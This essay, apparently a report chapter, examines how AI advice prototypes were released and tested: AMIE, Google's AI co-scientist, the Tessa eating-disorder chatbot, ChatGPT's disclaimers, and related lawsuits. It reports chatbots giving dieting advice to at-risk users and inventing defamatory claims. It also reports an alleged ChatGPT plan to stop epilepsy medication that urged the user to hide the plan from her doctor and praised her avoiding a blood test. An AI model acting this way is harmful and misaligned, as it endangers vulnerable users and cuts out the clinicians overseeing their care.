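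Of the releases discussed so far, AMIE's comes closest to testing whether people can safely receive a prototype's advice, because Google did more than restrict access. It designed each stage to answer a specific question and had a way to measure the answer, and in the clinic a doctor saw every patient afterwards. Someone who asks a chatbot the same questions at home has no supervisor or appointment, so the good results do not carry over to that setting.

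### The AI co-scientist

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. A researcher describes a goal in ordinary language, and several copies of Google's Gemini model, each with its own role, propose hypotheses and criticise them. The system ranks the hypotheses by comparing them in pairs and develops the best ones. The researcher receives proposals for experiments that a laboratory can run.

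Research organisations could apply for access through Google's "trusted tester" programme. Unlike the Test Kitchen's waiting list, this programme selected people who could judge the output. A biologist may notice that a hypothesis is old or impossible, and if they don't, the experiment should reveal the problem. If the proposal is safe to carry out, the remaining risk is mostly wasted time and money.

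The publicity reached far more people than the programme did. In the most widely reported example, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. Before they published their answer, the AI co-scientist proposed the same one in two days. The BBC's headline credited AI with cracking the superbug problem in two days.

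The headline left out how much information the system started with. The system had received a 2023 paper from Penadés's group showing that these elements use the tails of viruses to spread. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything was already published, but in different pieces, and that the system had put them together. Combining published findings is useful, and researchers often fail to do it, but it's a smaller achievement than solving the problem from nothing. Most people who read the headline had no way to try the system and see the difference.

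In December 2025, Google DeepMind offered the AI co-scientist to scientists at all 17 of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. This made it available to many more people, but they were still professional researchers who got access through their institutions.

### What a gate controls

The most dependable effect of limiting access to a prototype is that fewer people encounter its faults while its makers look for them, although the system itself is no safer. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a trial with 2,000 answers would have less than a one in five chance of producing any dangerous answers. Three million queries, about as many as Delphi received in its first weeks, would produce around 300.

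The other benefits depend on how the maker designs the gate.

| Prototype | Who could use it | Further limit on use | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA inside Google | Staff | Confidentiality | An edited transcript |
| AI Test Kitchen | People admitted from a waiting list | Three tasks | Those tasks, once admitted |
| AMIE in the clinic | Patients in a study | Human supervisors and a doctor's appointment | The published study |
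| AI co-scientist | Approved research organisations | Users' own expertise and experiments | Published examples |

Gated access also lets developers fix the faults one group of users finds before they admit the next. But this only reveals faults in the uses the developers permit, which were very few in the Test Kitchen.

Restricting access to a prototype does not stop claims about it from spreading. Lemoine published his conversation with LaMDA, and the story spread worldwide while almost nobody outside Google could use the model. He had combined several chat sessions and edited some of his own prompts, though not the replies. Readers could not repeat his questions in a more sceptical tone to see whether LaMDA would deny having feelings as readily as it had claimed them. By contrast, when people posted Delphi's verdicts, anyone could visit the site and test them.

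*Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022) reports that Lemoine also accused LaMDA of producing racist and anti-Muslim replies. Google answered that LaMDA had been through 11 ethics reviews, but that number does not show what the reviewers tested or found. The accusation was much more ordinary than the claim of sentience and, in principle, much easier to check, but the public could only choose between believing Lemoine and believing Google.

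### The case against gating

The people who control access to a prototype also choose its critics. They may choose well, as Google apparently did when it hired testers to attack LaMDA, but outsiders have to take this on trust. Google's history made it harder to trust the company's choices. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had led its team on ethical AI, and Kahn reports that the company forced out Gebru in 2020, after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, and Mitchell in 2021. Testers may also soften their public criticism to keep their access, even if nobody asks them to.

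Restricting access also makes replication harder, as it did with Google's earlier chatbot Meena. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times without success to contact GPT-2's developers about details of its training and evaluation, and could not tell whether their own data filtering matched the developers'. Independent replication matters even more in medicine, because doctors may eventually act on the findings. Google published a study of AMIE, which lets others examine the study's design but not run the system on their own patients.

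A maker could answer both objections without opening a public demo by giving access to independent researchers who choose their own tests and publish without the maker's approval. This would still keep casual visitors away, and the maker would mainly lose some control over bad news.

Competition is a harder problem, because a careful maker gives up users and feedback and may prevent little harm if the public is going to get a similar system anyway. On 30 November 2022, while Google was still admitting people to the Test Kitchen in stages, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone, so people still waiting for Google's chatbot could use another one. The following March, Google began letting people on a waiting list use Bard, a chatbot that was built on a version of LaMDA and was not limited to making lists and talking about dogs.

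This argument is weaker than it seems. The faults in a company's own system can still do harm after a rival releases one, particularly if people trust a large company's name more. Other developers may also hold back for a while, as happened after GPT-2. That restraint seems to last only until someone with enough money or motivation declines to join in, as two students did with GPT-2.

### The missing comparison

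No published study appears to measure how gating affects users or the public. The records of these systems contain few reports of people harmed by following their advice, but such reports would be rare even if the systems were poor. They had few users, most of whom signed confidentiality agreements, tried harmless tasks or had a professional available. There is also no ungated version of LaMDA or AMIE for comparison. Delphi and BlenderBot 3 can't serve that purpose because they were different systems with different tasks and publicity.

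OpenAI presented the GPT-2 release as a test case for staged release, but here too the effect of staging can't be isolated, because every stage also brought a larger model, more partners and greater public awareness. It is reasonable to believe that gates limit exposure, since they reduce the number of people who can use a prototype. It is unclear whether the people who are given access rely less on wrong advice, and Lemoine's case is a reason not to assume that they do.

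A developer with a waiting list could test fairly easily whether restricting a prototype changes how often people act on its answers. It could admit applicants in random order, give some the narrow version and others the open one, and later ask both groups whether they had acted on the answers. The Test Kitchen had a waiting list, restricted tasks and a rating button, but Google has not reported such a comparison.

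## Tessa: an eating-disorder chatbot that changed after its trial

Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, was released to the public with better evidence behind it than Delphi, Galactica or BlenderBot 3. University researchers had written its replies in advance and tested it in a randomised trial with 700 women. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, put it on its website in February 2022. Fifteen months later NEDA took it down because it was giving visitors dieting advice. By then the chatbot could also generate new replies, which the trial version could not.

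### A course with prewritten replies

Tessa delivered a course called Body Positive, which the researchers had adapted from an older online programme. The older programme worked better with a human moderator, but The Hospitalist (2022) reports that moderators spent over 45 minutes with participants, which made the moderated version too expensive to offer widely. The researchers hoped a chatbot could provide some of the same encouragement cheaply.

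The course had an introduction and eight conversations, on subjects such as exercise, bingeing and critical comments. The company X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the software, which used AI to classify a user's message as positive, negative or unsure and then sent a matching prewritten reply. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* therefore says Tessa was not truly rule-based. That is fair, but the researchers could still read every reply in the course before any user did.

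Otherwise harmless praise from the chatbot could do harm when it followed the wrong message. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that the chatbot praised a user who said they had felt best about their body when underweight, and another who set "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal. The team read transcripts every month for six months and replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. After 10 March 2020, they found only a few minor errors in 26,305 lines of users' comments.

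The team also found that changes to the chatbot could cause new faults. When they added a reminder for some users, the unsubscribe function stopped working. Chan and colleagues therefore recommended reviewing transcripts regularly, even after a chatbot is "finalized".

### What the trial found

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), by the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, reports the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot (352) or a waiting list (348) and followed them for six months.

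| Outcome, chatbot compared with waiting list | At 3 months | At 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | Larger reduction (*d* = −0.20) | Larger reduction (*d* = −0.19) |
| Acceptance of thinness as an ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | Larger reduction (*d* = −0.29) | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
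| Odds of remaining without a clinical eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

The statistic *d* is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A *d* of 0.20 is small. It means roughly that the average woman using the chatbot improved more than 58% of the women on the waiting list did. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

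The result for new eating disorders could matter more. If, for example, 90% of the waiting-list group had remained well, the odds would be 9 to 1. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 2.13 gives about 19 to 1, or 95%, so the chatbot would have halved new cases from 10% to 5%. The odds ratio is imprecise, however, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.26 to 3.59.

Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who advised NEDA on research, told The Hospitalist that the design was "very preliminary". The women in the comparison group were on a waiting list and got nothing, so the trial could not show whether Tessa was better than, for instance, a good leaflet. Still, the evidence was respectable for a free prevention course.

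### From the trial to NEDA's website

Fitzsimmons-Craft called Tessa's move to NEDA's website the "fastest research-to-practice translation I've ever seen". She also told The Hospitalist that NEDA would offer Tessa both to people at high risk of an eating disorder and to people who screened positive for one. However, the Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that NEDA meant it only for visitors at risk. The difference matters because the trial had tested Tessa for prevention and gave no evidence that it was safe for people who were already ill.

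Later in 2022, Cass added what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature used generative AI, so the chatbot could now compose answers that nobody had read beforehand.

Then NEDA closed its human helpline. KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* quotes a recorded call on 31 March 2023 in which NEDA's board chair told the staff, who had just formed a union, that they would lose their jobs, and announced "a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology". NEDA denied that the union influenced the decision, and later denied that Tessa was a replacement. The helpline had been struggling, with nearly 70,000 people using it in 2022 and some waiting up to 11 days for a reply.

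Whatever NEDA intended, people who had read about the helpline's closure had reason to bring Tessa the questions they would have asked a person, but the researchers had designed it to lead users through a course. According to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot*, Fitzsimmons-Craft had said it was "not an open-ended tool for you to talk to".

### The dieting advice

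Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in late May and asked how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa suggested "healthy eating habits" and, when she asked for details, a daily calorie limit and a weekly weight-loss target. According to CBS News, it also recommended calipers for measuring body fat and suggested where to buy them. Maxwell noticed that it criticised society's beauty standards while giving her this advice. One would expect this mixture if Tessa alternated between text from the course and generated answers.

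Tessa gave the same weight-loss target to Alexis Conason, a psychologist who specialises in eating disorders. The Daily Beast's *Eating Disorder Group Unaware of Chatbot’s AI Upgrade Before It Went Rogue* reports that some users said Tessa gave them diet advice even after they told it they had an eating disorder. NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's claims, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*, and later deleted its statement. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

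The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) notes that the target could be considered generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health. The same advice is dangerous for someone with anorexia. Rauws said that Cass had restricted the generative feature to authoritative sources, but this may not have helped, because a good source on weight loss for the general public could easily contain this advice.

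NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had found about 25 harmful messages among the 25,000 exchanged over the holiday weekend, or 0.1%. If half of the 25,000 were from users, the rate among Tessa's own messages was 0.2%. Thompson told VentureBeat, in *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), that "bad actors" had been trying to trick the chatbot. Some users may have been doing so, but Maxwell's opening question was an ordinary one for NEDA's website.

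The press accounts come mainly from people who were testing Tessa, and none identifies anyone who followed its advice and became ill. Someone who did might never have connected a relapse with the chatbot or told a journalist.

### Who knew that Tessa had changed

The three parties gave different accounts to Michigan Public, The Wall Street Journal and WIRED (*An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice*, 2023).

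| Event | NEDA | Fitzsimmons-Craft | Cass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative feature added in 2022 | Nobody told NEDA, which would have refused | Had no part in the chatbot's current development | The contract allowed the upgrade |
| Advice in October 2022 to eat only "healthy" snacks | Passed on the complaint | Her team did not write it | It was prewritten, not generated |
| An unsuitable generated answer in early 2023 | Thompson did not know which incident Cass meant | No account reported | NEDA reported it and Cass dealt with it right away |
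| Dieting advice in May 2023 | Against NEDA's policy | Did not know how it got into Tessa | The answer came with advice to consult a healthcare provider |

Cass certainly knew about the upgrade, although Rauws did not say whether Tessa had generative features when The Wall Street Journal first asked. NEDA probably did not know. Its spokesperson told Gizmodo days before the takedown that Tessa "can't go off script", and Thompson still called it a closed system afterwards in Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023). NEDA would have been foolish to say this if it had known about the upgrade. Without the text of the contract, it is hard to judge whether Cass was entitled to make the change without asking NEDA.

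NEDA did have a warning, though. Seven months before the takedown, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organisation, complained about Tessa's advice on snacks. Rauws and Fitzsimmons-Craft seem to contradict each other about this advice, but they could both be right if somebody else added it to the prewritten replies after the trial. In that case, Tessa already differed from the tested version before anyone noticed a generated answer, and a rule that applied only to generative AI would not have covered that change.

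### How the trial came to vouch for untested advice

The trial supported the claim that a fixed course reduced certain risks in women who had enrolled in it. NEDA reasonably relied on that claim when it adopted Tessa. Cass then changed how the software answered questions, but the chatbot kept its name and NEDA kept describing it as the researchers' programme. Anyone who looked up the evidence for Tessa would have found a successful randomised trial, with no indication that the current version could write its own replies.

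Visitors found Tessa on the website of NEDA, the largest American non-profit devoted to eating disorders, and could assume that experts had approved its advice. Conason told Yahoo Life that people often visit the site when they are only beginning to think about changing, so advice there to keep restricting food can seem like permission to continue. This is plausible, but nobody measured how much NEDA's name increased trust in Tessa. Blanchard and colleagues say that the effect of branded interfaces on users' judgment is understudied in general.

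*All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, an academic commentary on AI in the field of eating disorders, repeats this confusion. It cites Tessa's suspension as evidence that flaws can occur despite "validation through randomized controlled trials", but the trial had not validated the feature that Cass added later. Although the case gives little reason to doubt trials, it does show the need to check which version a trial tested.

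### Which safeguard would have caught it

Tessa already had disclaimers. Rauws said they came with the generated answers, and the original course had warned users that the chatbot would say things that "may seem off". Neither stopped the advice from reaching people. Telling a reader to consult a healthcare provider is also weak protection here, since by Fitzsimmons-Craft's estimate only 20% of people with eating disorders get formal help. Dieting tips may also do their damage when a vulnerable person reads them, before that person has checked anything. (Experiments on whether warnings change behaviour are a separate matter.)

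Screening users would have done more. In the pilot study, the researchers used a questionnaire to direct people with a likely eating disorder to other help. If NEDA had enforced such a check, fewer ill people would have reached Tessa. Although the questionnaire identified 90% of people with anorexia, it identified only 55% of those with purging disorder, so nearly half of that group would still have got through. Weight-loss tips are also unsuitable for the intended users, because worry about weight puts them at risk. Strict screening might even have delayed the discovery of the tips by keeping out Maxwell and the others who tested the chatbot.

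A rule requiring changed systems to be tested again would fit this failure best. A tester who asked the new generative feature twenty questions about food and weight would probably have seen the problem. But a test with poorly chosen questions could have missed the feature entirely. Gizmodo's reporter, for example, typed "I hate my body" and got no reply.

Regular reading of transcripts would have added little work. In the pilot study, each reviewer read 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month in two hours or less. If one message in 1,000 was harmful, a random sample of 4,500 would have about a 99% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.999⁴⁵⁰⁰). The rate was probably lower in a normal month than on a weekend when many people came to ask about dieting, so one reviewer might have needed several months to find one, but Tessa had been public for fifteen months.

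Companies update software constantly and can't run a six-month trial with 700 women after every correction, but they can match the test to the size of the change. If a company rewords a reply, it may be enough for a clinician to read it. A company that replaces prewritten answers with a generative model needs a new safety test before release, and a new trial before citing the old results as evidence that the system works.

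Such a rule also works only if someone reports the change. NEDA could not retest a version it did not know existed, so its agreement with Cass needed to require notice and approval of changes. After the takedown, Thompson promised that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all of its content, which was the right condition and one NEDA could have set in 2022.

### Testing the model together with the person

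A test needs to include users as well as the right version of the system. The best evidence for this is Bean and colleagues' 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, in which language models identified 94.9% of medical conditions on their own, but people using them identified fewer than 34.5%. The University of Oxford calls it the largest user study of language models helping the public with medical decisions (*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026).

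Doctors helped the researchers write ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The 1,298 UK participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models or to a control group, who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+.

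Participants who had a model identified the condition no more often than the control group. Only 43% chose the right next step, according to Riddle (2026) in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*.

Much of the loss came from what people told the model. Andrew Bean, one of the researchers, described two participants with nearly the same scenario. One mentioned "the worst headache I've ever had", and the model told them to go to the emergency room. The other left that phrase out, and the model recommended aspirin and staying at home, although the condition was life-threatening. Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. It argues that tests should check whether a model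 asks the key questions first, which an exam can't do if its prompts already contain all the facts.

heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* points out that the three models, all from 2024, were current when the study began, but that much better ones were available by the time it was published. OpenAI replied that it had addressed some of the concerns in newer versions. That may well be true, particularly if newer models ask more questions, and 34.5% shouldn't be quoted as the success rate of people using a chatbot today. But as with Tessa, the system has changed since it was tested, and only another test with users can show how much the improvement helps them. Higher scores for the model alone can't show this, because the 2024 models already scored nearly 95%.

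The study's setting was also artificial, because its participants were healthy people reading about invented symptoms. Someone who is ill might try harder and know more about how they feel, or might be too frightened to describe it clearly. Tessa's trial was more realistic in that the women had the concerns the course addressed, but they had enrolled in a course rather than come to a website with a question.

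Some developers in the same field now test their chatbots separately in public use. The makers of JEM, a body-image chatbot with prewritten replies, first tried it in a research setting, then surveyed users for six months after organisations in Australia and Canada had put it online (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026, *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*). A survey can miss people who stopped using the chatbot or came to harm, so it does not replace a trial, but it does collect evidence from people who use the released version.

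## ChatGPT: a research preview that became a general adviser

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", with a notice on the opening screen that the system was "not intended to give advice". OpenAI has since changed both the software and its description of it, whereas NEDA kept the same description of Tessa when the software changed. Three years after the release, hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, many of them for advice, and courts had started to rule on the legal effect of its warnings.

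### From "not intended to give advice" to a health section

OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that it wanted user feedback to learn about ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses. Users could report bad answers through the interface and enter a contest for up to $500 in credits. OpenAI was particularly interested in harmful output from ordinary use ("real-world, non-adversarial conditions"), although its notice about advice discouraged some of that use.

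The first limitation in the post was that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. One stage of training rewarded answers like those that human trainers ranked highly, with no source of truth to check them against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. And imitating answers that people had written trained the model to state things that those people knew but it might not.

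ChatGPT also tended to guess what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. This is a serious weakness in an adviser, as Bean and colleagues later showed in a medical study where participants left out symptoms. The model also kept repeating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. OpenAI listed this as a fault of style, although the phrase reminded users what they were talking to.

Communications of the ACM reported that more than a million people tried ChatGPT within a few days of its release. By August 2025 it had 700 million weekly users, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI reworded its warnings several times during that period.

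| When | Where | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Opening screen | A free research preview that may give incorrect information and is "not intended to give advice" |
| 2023 | Line under the text box | ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts |
| By 2024 | The same line | "ChatGPT can make mistakes", with a suggestion to check important information |
| October 2025 | Usage policy | No tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement of a licensed professional |
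| January 2026 | Announcement of a health section | "Not intended for diagnosis or treatment" |

The 2022 notice ruled out a whole kind of use. Its replacement leaves users to decide which answers are important enough to check and doesn't explain how to check them. In 2026, Blanchard and colleagues still described "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as the standard warning.

OpenAI deals with professional advice mainly in documents that most users probably never open. Its terms of use say that people should not treat the output as "a substitute for professional advice". After the October 2025 policy appeared, social media posts claimed that ChatGPT would no longer answer medical or legal questions. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. The policy restricts how people may use the service, so ChatGPT still answers users who ask about a rash.

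The health section, which OpenAI first opened to people on a waiting list, lets users connect their medical records. The section is hard to reconcile with the 2022 notice, though OpenAI could fairly reply that its models had improved a great deal by the time the section opened. The launch post now begins with a note that ChatGPT "has evolved substantially".

The meaning of "research preview" has also changed since 2022, when the label came with a free service and a request for feedback. In January 2026 Anthropic used it for Cowork, an agent that works with the files on a user's computer, which it first offered to subscribers on its most expensive plans. A month later OpenAI used it for a fast coding model available to customers paying $200 a month. The label now means roughly what "beta" has long meant in software, and users can't infer from it that a system is unfit for serious work.

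### Fewer disclaimers inside the answers

A chatbot can also warn people within an answer, for instance by writing that it is an AI and not qualified to give medical advice. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often 17 language models did this. They collected 500 medical questions like those people type into search engines, 100 in each of five categories, and asked each model every question three times between February and April 2025.

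| Year of the models' release | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The drop is large but less steady than the yearly figures suggest. The only model from 2022 was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and much of its 26.3% disclaimer rate came from mental health questions, where 80.7% of its answers had a disclaimer. It averaged under 13% on the other four categories. Most of the 2024 figure came from one Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. Without it, the 2024 average falls from 7.5% to about 1.3%, if all nine models from that year count equally. Most developers' models had apparently stopped adding disclaimers by 2024, and Google's followed a year later.

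Sharma and colleagues counted a warning only if it mentioned the model's own limits, so an answer that only told the user to see a doctor did not count. They also queried the models through an API, which returns the answer without the surrounding web page, so they did not count the line under ChatGPT's text box. A person using the website in 2025 still saw a general warning on the page, but very rarely saw one in the answer.

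The study also covered medical images, but its headline figure for them is doubtful. Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. But they also report that Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, added a disclaimer to 68.8% of its answers on chest X-rays and more than a quarter of those on mammograms and skin images. Weighting the four models equally would give an average of about 10%.

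Nobody outside the companies knows why the disclaimers disappeared. Sharma and colleagues found that models which interpreted images more accurately included fewer of them. This could mean that developers dropped the warnings as the models improved, or only that newer models are both more accurate and less inclined to warn. Efforts to make ChatGPT less repetitive may also have contributed. The phrases that Sharma and colleagues searched for included variations of "I am an AI", and OpenAI's launch post had listed repeating that sort of statement as a flaw to correct.

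They recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. They counted disclaimers but didn't measure what readers did with them, so their results can't show that this would help. The results do show that the old disclaimers were badly placed. Across all the models, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but only 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medicine safety. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which warned people most about mental health, added a disclaimer to just 0.3% of its answers on medicines.

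### Walters: warnings that helped the company

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him without a trial on 19 May 2025, the ABA Journal reported.

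Cason gave three independent reasons, and the warnings mattered for two of them. The first was that a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers, knew from experience that ChatGPT could make things up, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's training data ended. Cason held that a reasonable user in that position would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it (ruling quoted in Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

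The second reason was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. As a public figure, he had to show "actual malice", which means that OpenAI knew the statement was false or acted recklessly. Cason cited OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them as evidence against actual malice. She also found no negligence. She rejected the argument that releasing a system known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, because that would make OpenAI liable for every false statement, however careful it had been. The third reason was that Walters had, by his own admission, suffered no loss.

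Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who passes on a rumour after saying it might not be true. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he asked whether "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" should be enough to escape liability. The ruling doesn't fully resolve his objection, because the disclaimers were only part of the reason Riehl doubted the accusation. Riehl sat on the foundation's board. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that he already knew about the lawsuit, and within an hour and a half he had established that the summary was false.

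Goldman, a law professor who thought the suit should never have been brought, warns against drawing broad lessons from such a weak case. He notes that if disclaimers alone could defeat a defamation claim, such lawsuits would be pointless. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, doubts that courts will keep giving warnings so much weight. As people come to trust AI and use it for everyday decisions, it becomes harder to argue that a reasonable user wouldn't believe it. A developer that advertises reliable answers also weakens the argument that won the case for OpenAI.

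### Moffatt: a customer who was entitled to believe the chatbot

Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight in November 2022. The chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada did not allow this and refused Moffatt a refund. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

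To succeed in a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its information was wrong, that it was careless in giving that information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. The tribunal considered the reliance reasonable because Air Canada could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.

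The airline had not shown that it warned Moffatt about the chatbot, so this ruling does not establish that disclaimers don't work. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's written decision records that the airline relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* explains that the tribunal could not consider those terms because the airline never supplied them. The airline also offered no evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot. Sookman suspects that a company with such evidence might be able to argue that an answer was wrong but not negligent. He also mentions a report that the chatbot did not use AI.

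### Why the results differ

| | Walters v. OpenAI | Moffatt v. Air Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Defamation | Negligent misrepresentation |
| Who read the false statement | A journalist, who disbelieved it | The customer, who believed it |
| Who sued | The person it was about | The person who read it |
| Relationship with the company | None that mattered to the claim | Customer |
| Warnings in evidence | Repeated warnings about errors | None about the chatbot |
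| Loss | None | The difference in fare |

In a defamation case, the harm depends on what other people believe about the plaintiff. Walters never saw OpenAI's warnings, but they could still protect his reputation if they made Riehl doubt what he read. In a case about bad advice, the person harmed is the reader, and the question is whether that reader was entitled to rely on the answer.

So the two decisions do not conflict, and either might have gone the other way if a few facts had been different. If Riehl had been new to ChatGPT and had repeated the accusation in print, at least one reader would have believed it and Walters would probably have suffered a real loss, although he would still have had to prove fault. If Air Canada had written beside each answer that only the bereavement page was authoritative, Moffatt would have found it harder to show that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot,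 although the tribunal might still have asked why the airline offered a chatbot whose answers nobody should use.

A research demo falls between these two cases. Its users act on the advice themselves, as Moffatt did, but they are often not customers and have usually seen a warning. Someone harmed by a Delphi verdict would probably have struggled to show that AI2 owed them a duty of care. A paying ChatGPT subscriber has a stronger argument, but neither case decides whether OpenAI owes them that duty.

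### When the promise is the problem

The American company DoNotPay advertised its online service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. An FTC order made final in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also forbids the company to advertise that the service can replace a professional unless it has evidence.

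The FTC's complaint concerned the gap between what DoNotPay promised and what it had tested. Unlike a private plaintiff, the FTC did not need to find a customer who had lost a case because of a bad document. DoNotPay settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Still, the order bears on framing in a way that Walters and Moffatt do not. The FTC has long held that a disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot cure a false one. A maker who promises expert help in large type therefore can't count on small print to make the promise lawful. Galactica's site similarly combined bold promises with blunt warnings, although it was free.

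### The suit over Bowen Wan's death

Unlike Walters and Moffatt, a suit filed in San Francisco on 27 October 2026 alleges that someone was physically harmed after following a general chatbot's advice. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking the drug that controlled her seizures and that this contributed to her death. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) lists OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. The eight claims include negligence, product liability and wrongful death.

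The complaint gives the following account. Wan had been told she would lose her job at Amazon, and she worried that her seizure drug, lamotrigine, would make her less fluent in interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about lowering her dose, and it wrote a plan to reduce the dose to zero over about 25 days. Before a doctor's appointment on 29 January, ChatGPT advised her not to mention the plan. When she declined a blood test that would have measured the drug, it praised her "very robust avoidance strategy". *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds* (Cara, 2026) adds that when Wan later described possible seizures, ChatGPT allegedly reassured her they were only withdrawal symptoms. She died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

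OpenAI called the death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT. It retired the model, GPT-4o, on 13 February, the day before a family friend found her body. As of the end of October, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

The parties are likely to dispute causation. EconoTimes cites the drug's US label, which warns that stopping abruptly may bring more seizures and calls for lowering the dose over at least two weeks. The alleged plan was longer than that, so its length is probably not the strongest part of the parents' case. They also allege that she was coming off a drug she depended on without her doctor's knowledge, and that ChatGPT encouraged her not to tell the doctor.

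Cara reports that ChatGPT did at times tell Wan to talk to her doctor. Wan had exchanged more than 270,000 messages with it, about 1,500 a week in 2025, so by then any standing notice on the page would have been very familiar. For a question about epilepsy medicine, the obvious checks are a doctor and a blood test. If the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT advised her to hide the plan from her doctor and approved of her avoiding a blood test, and no notice at the foot of a page can make up for that.

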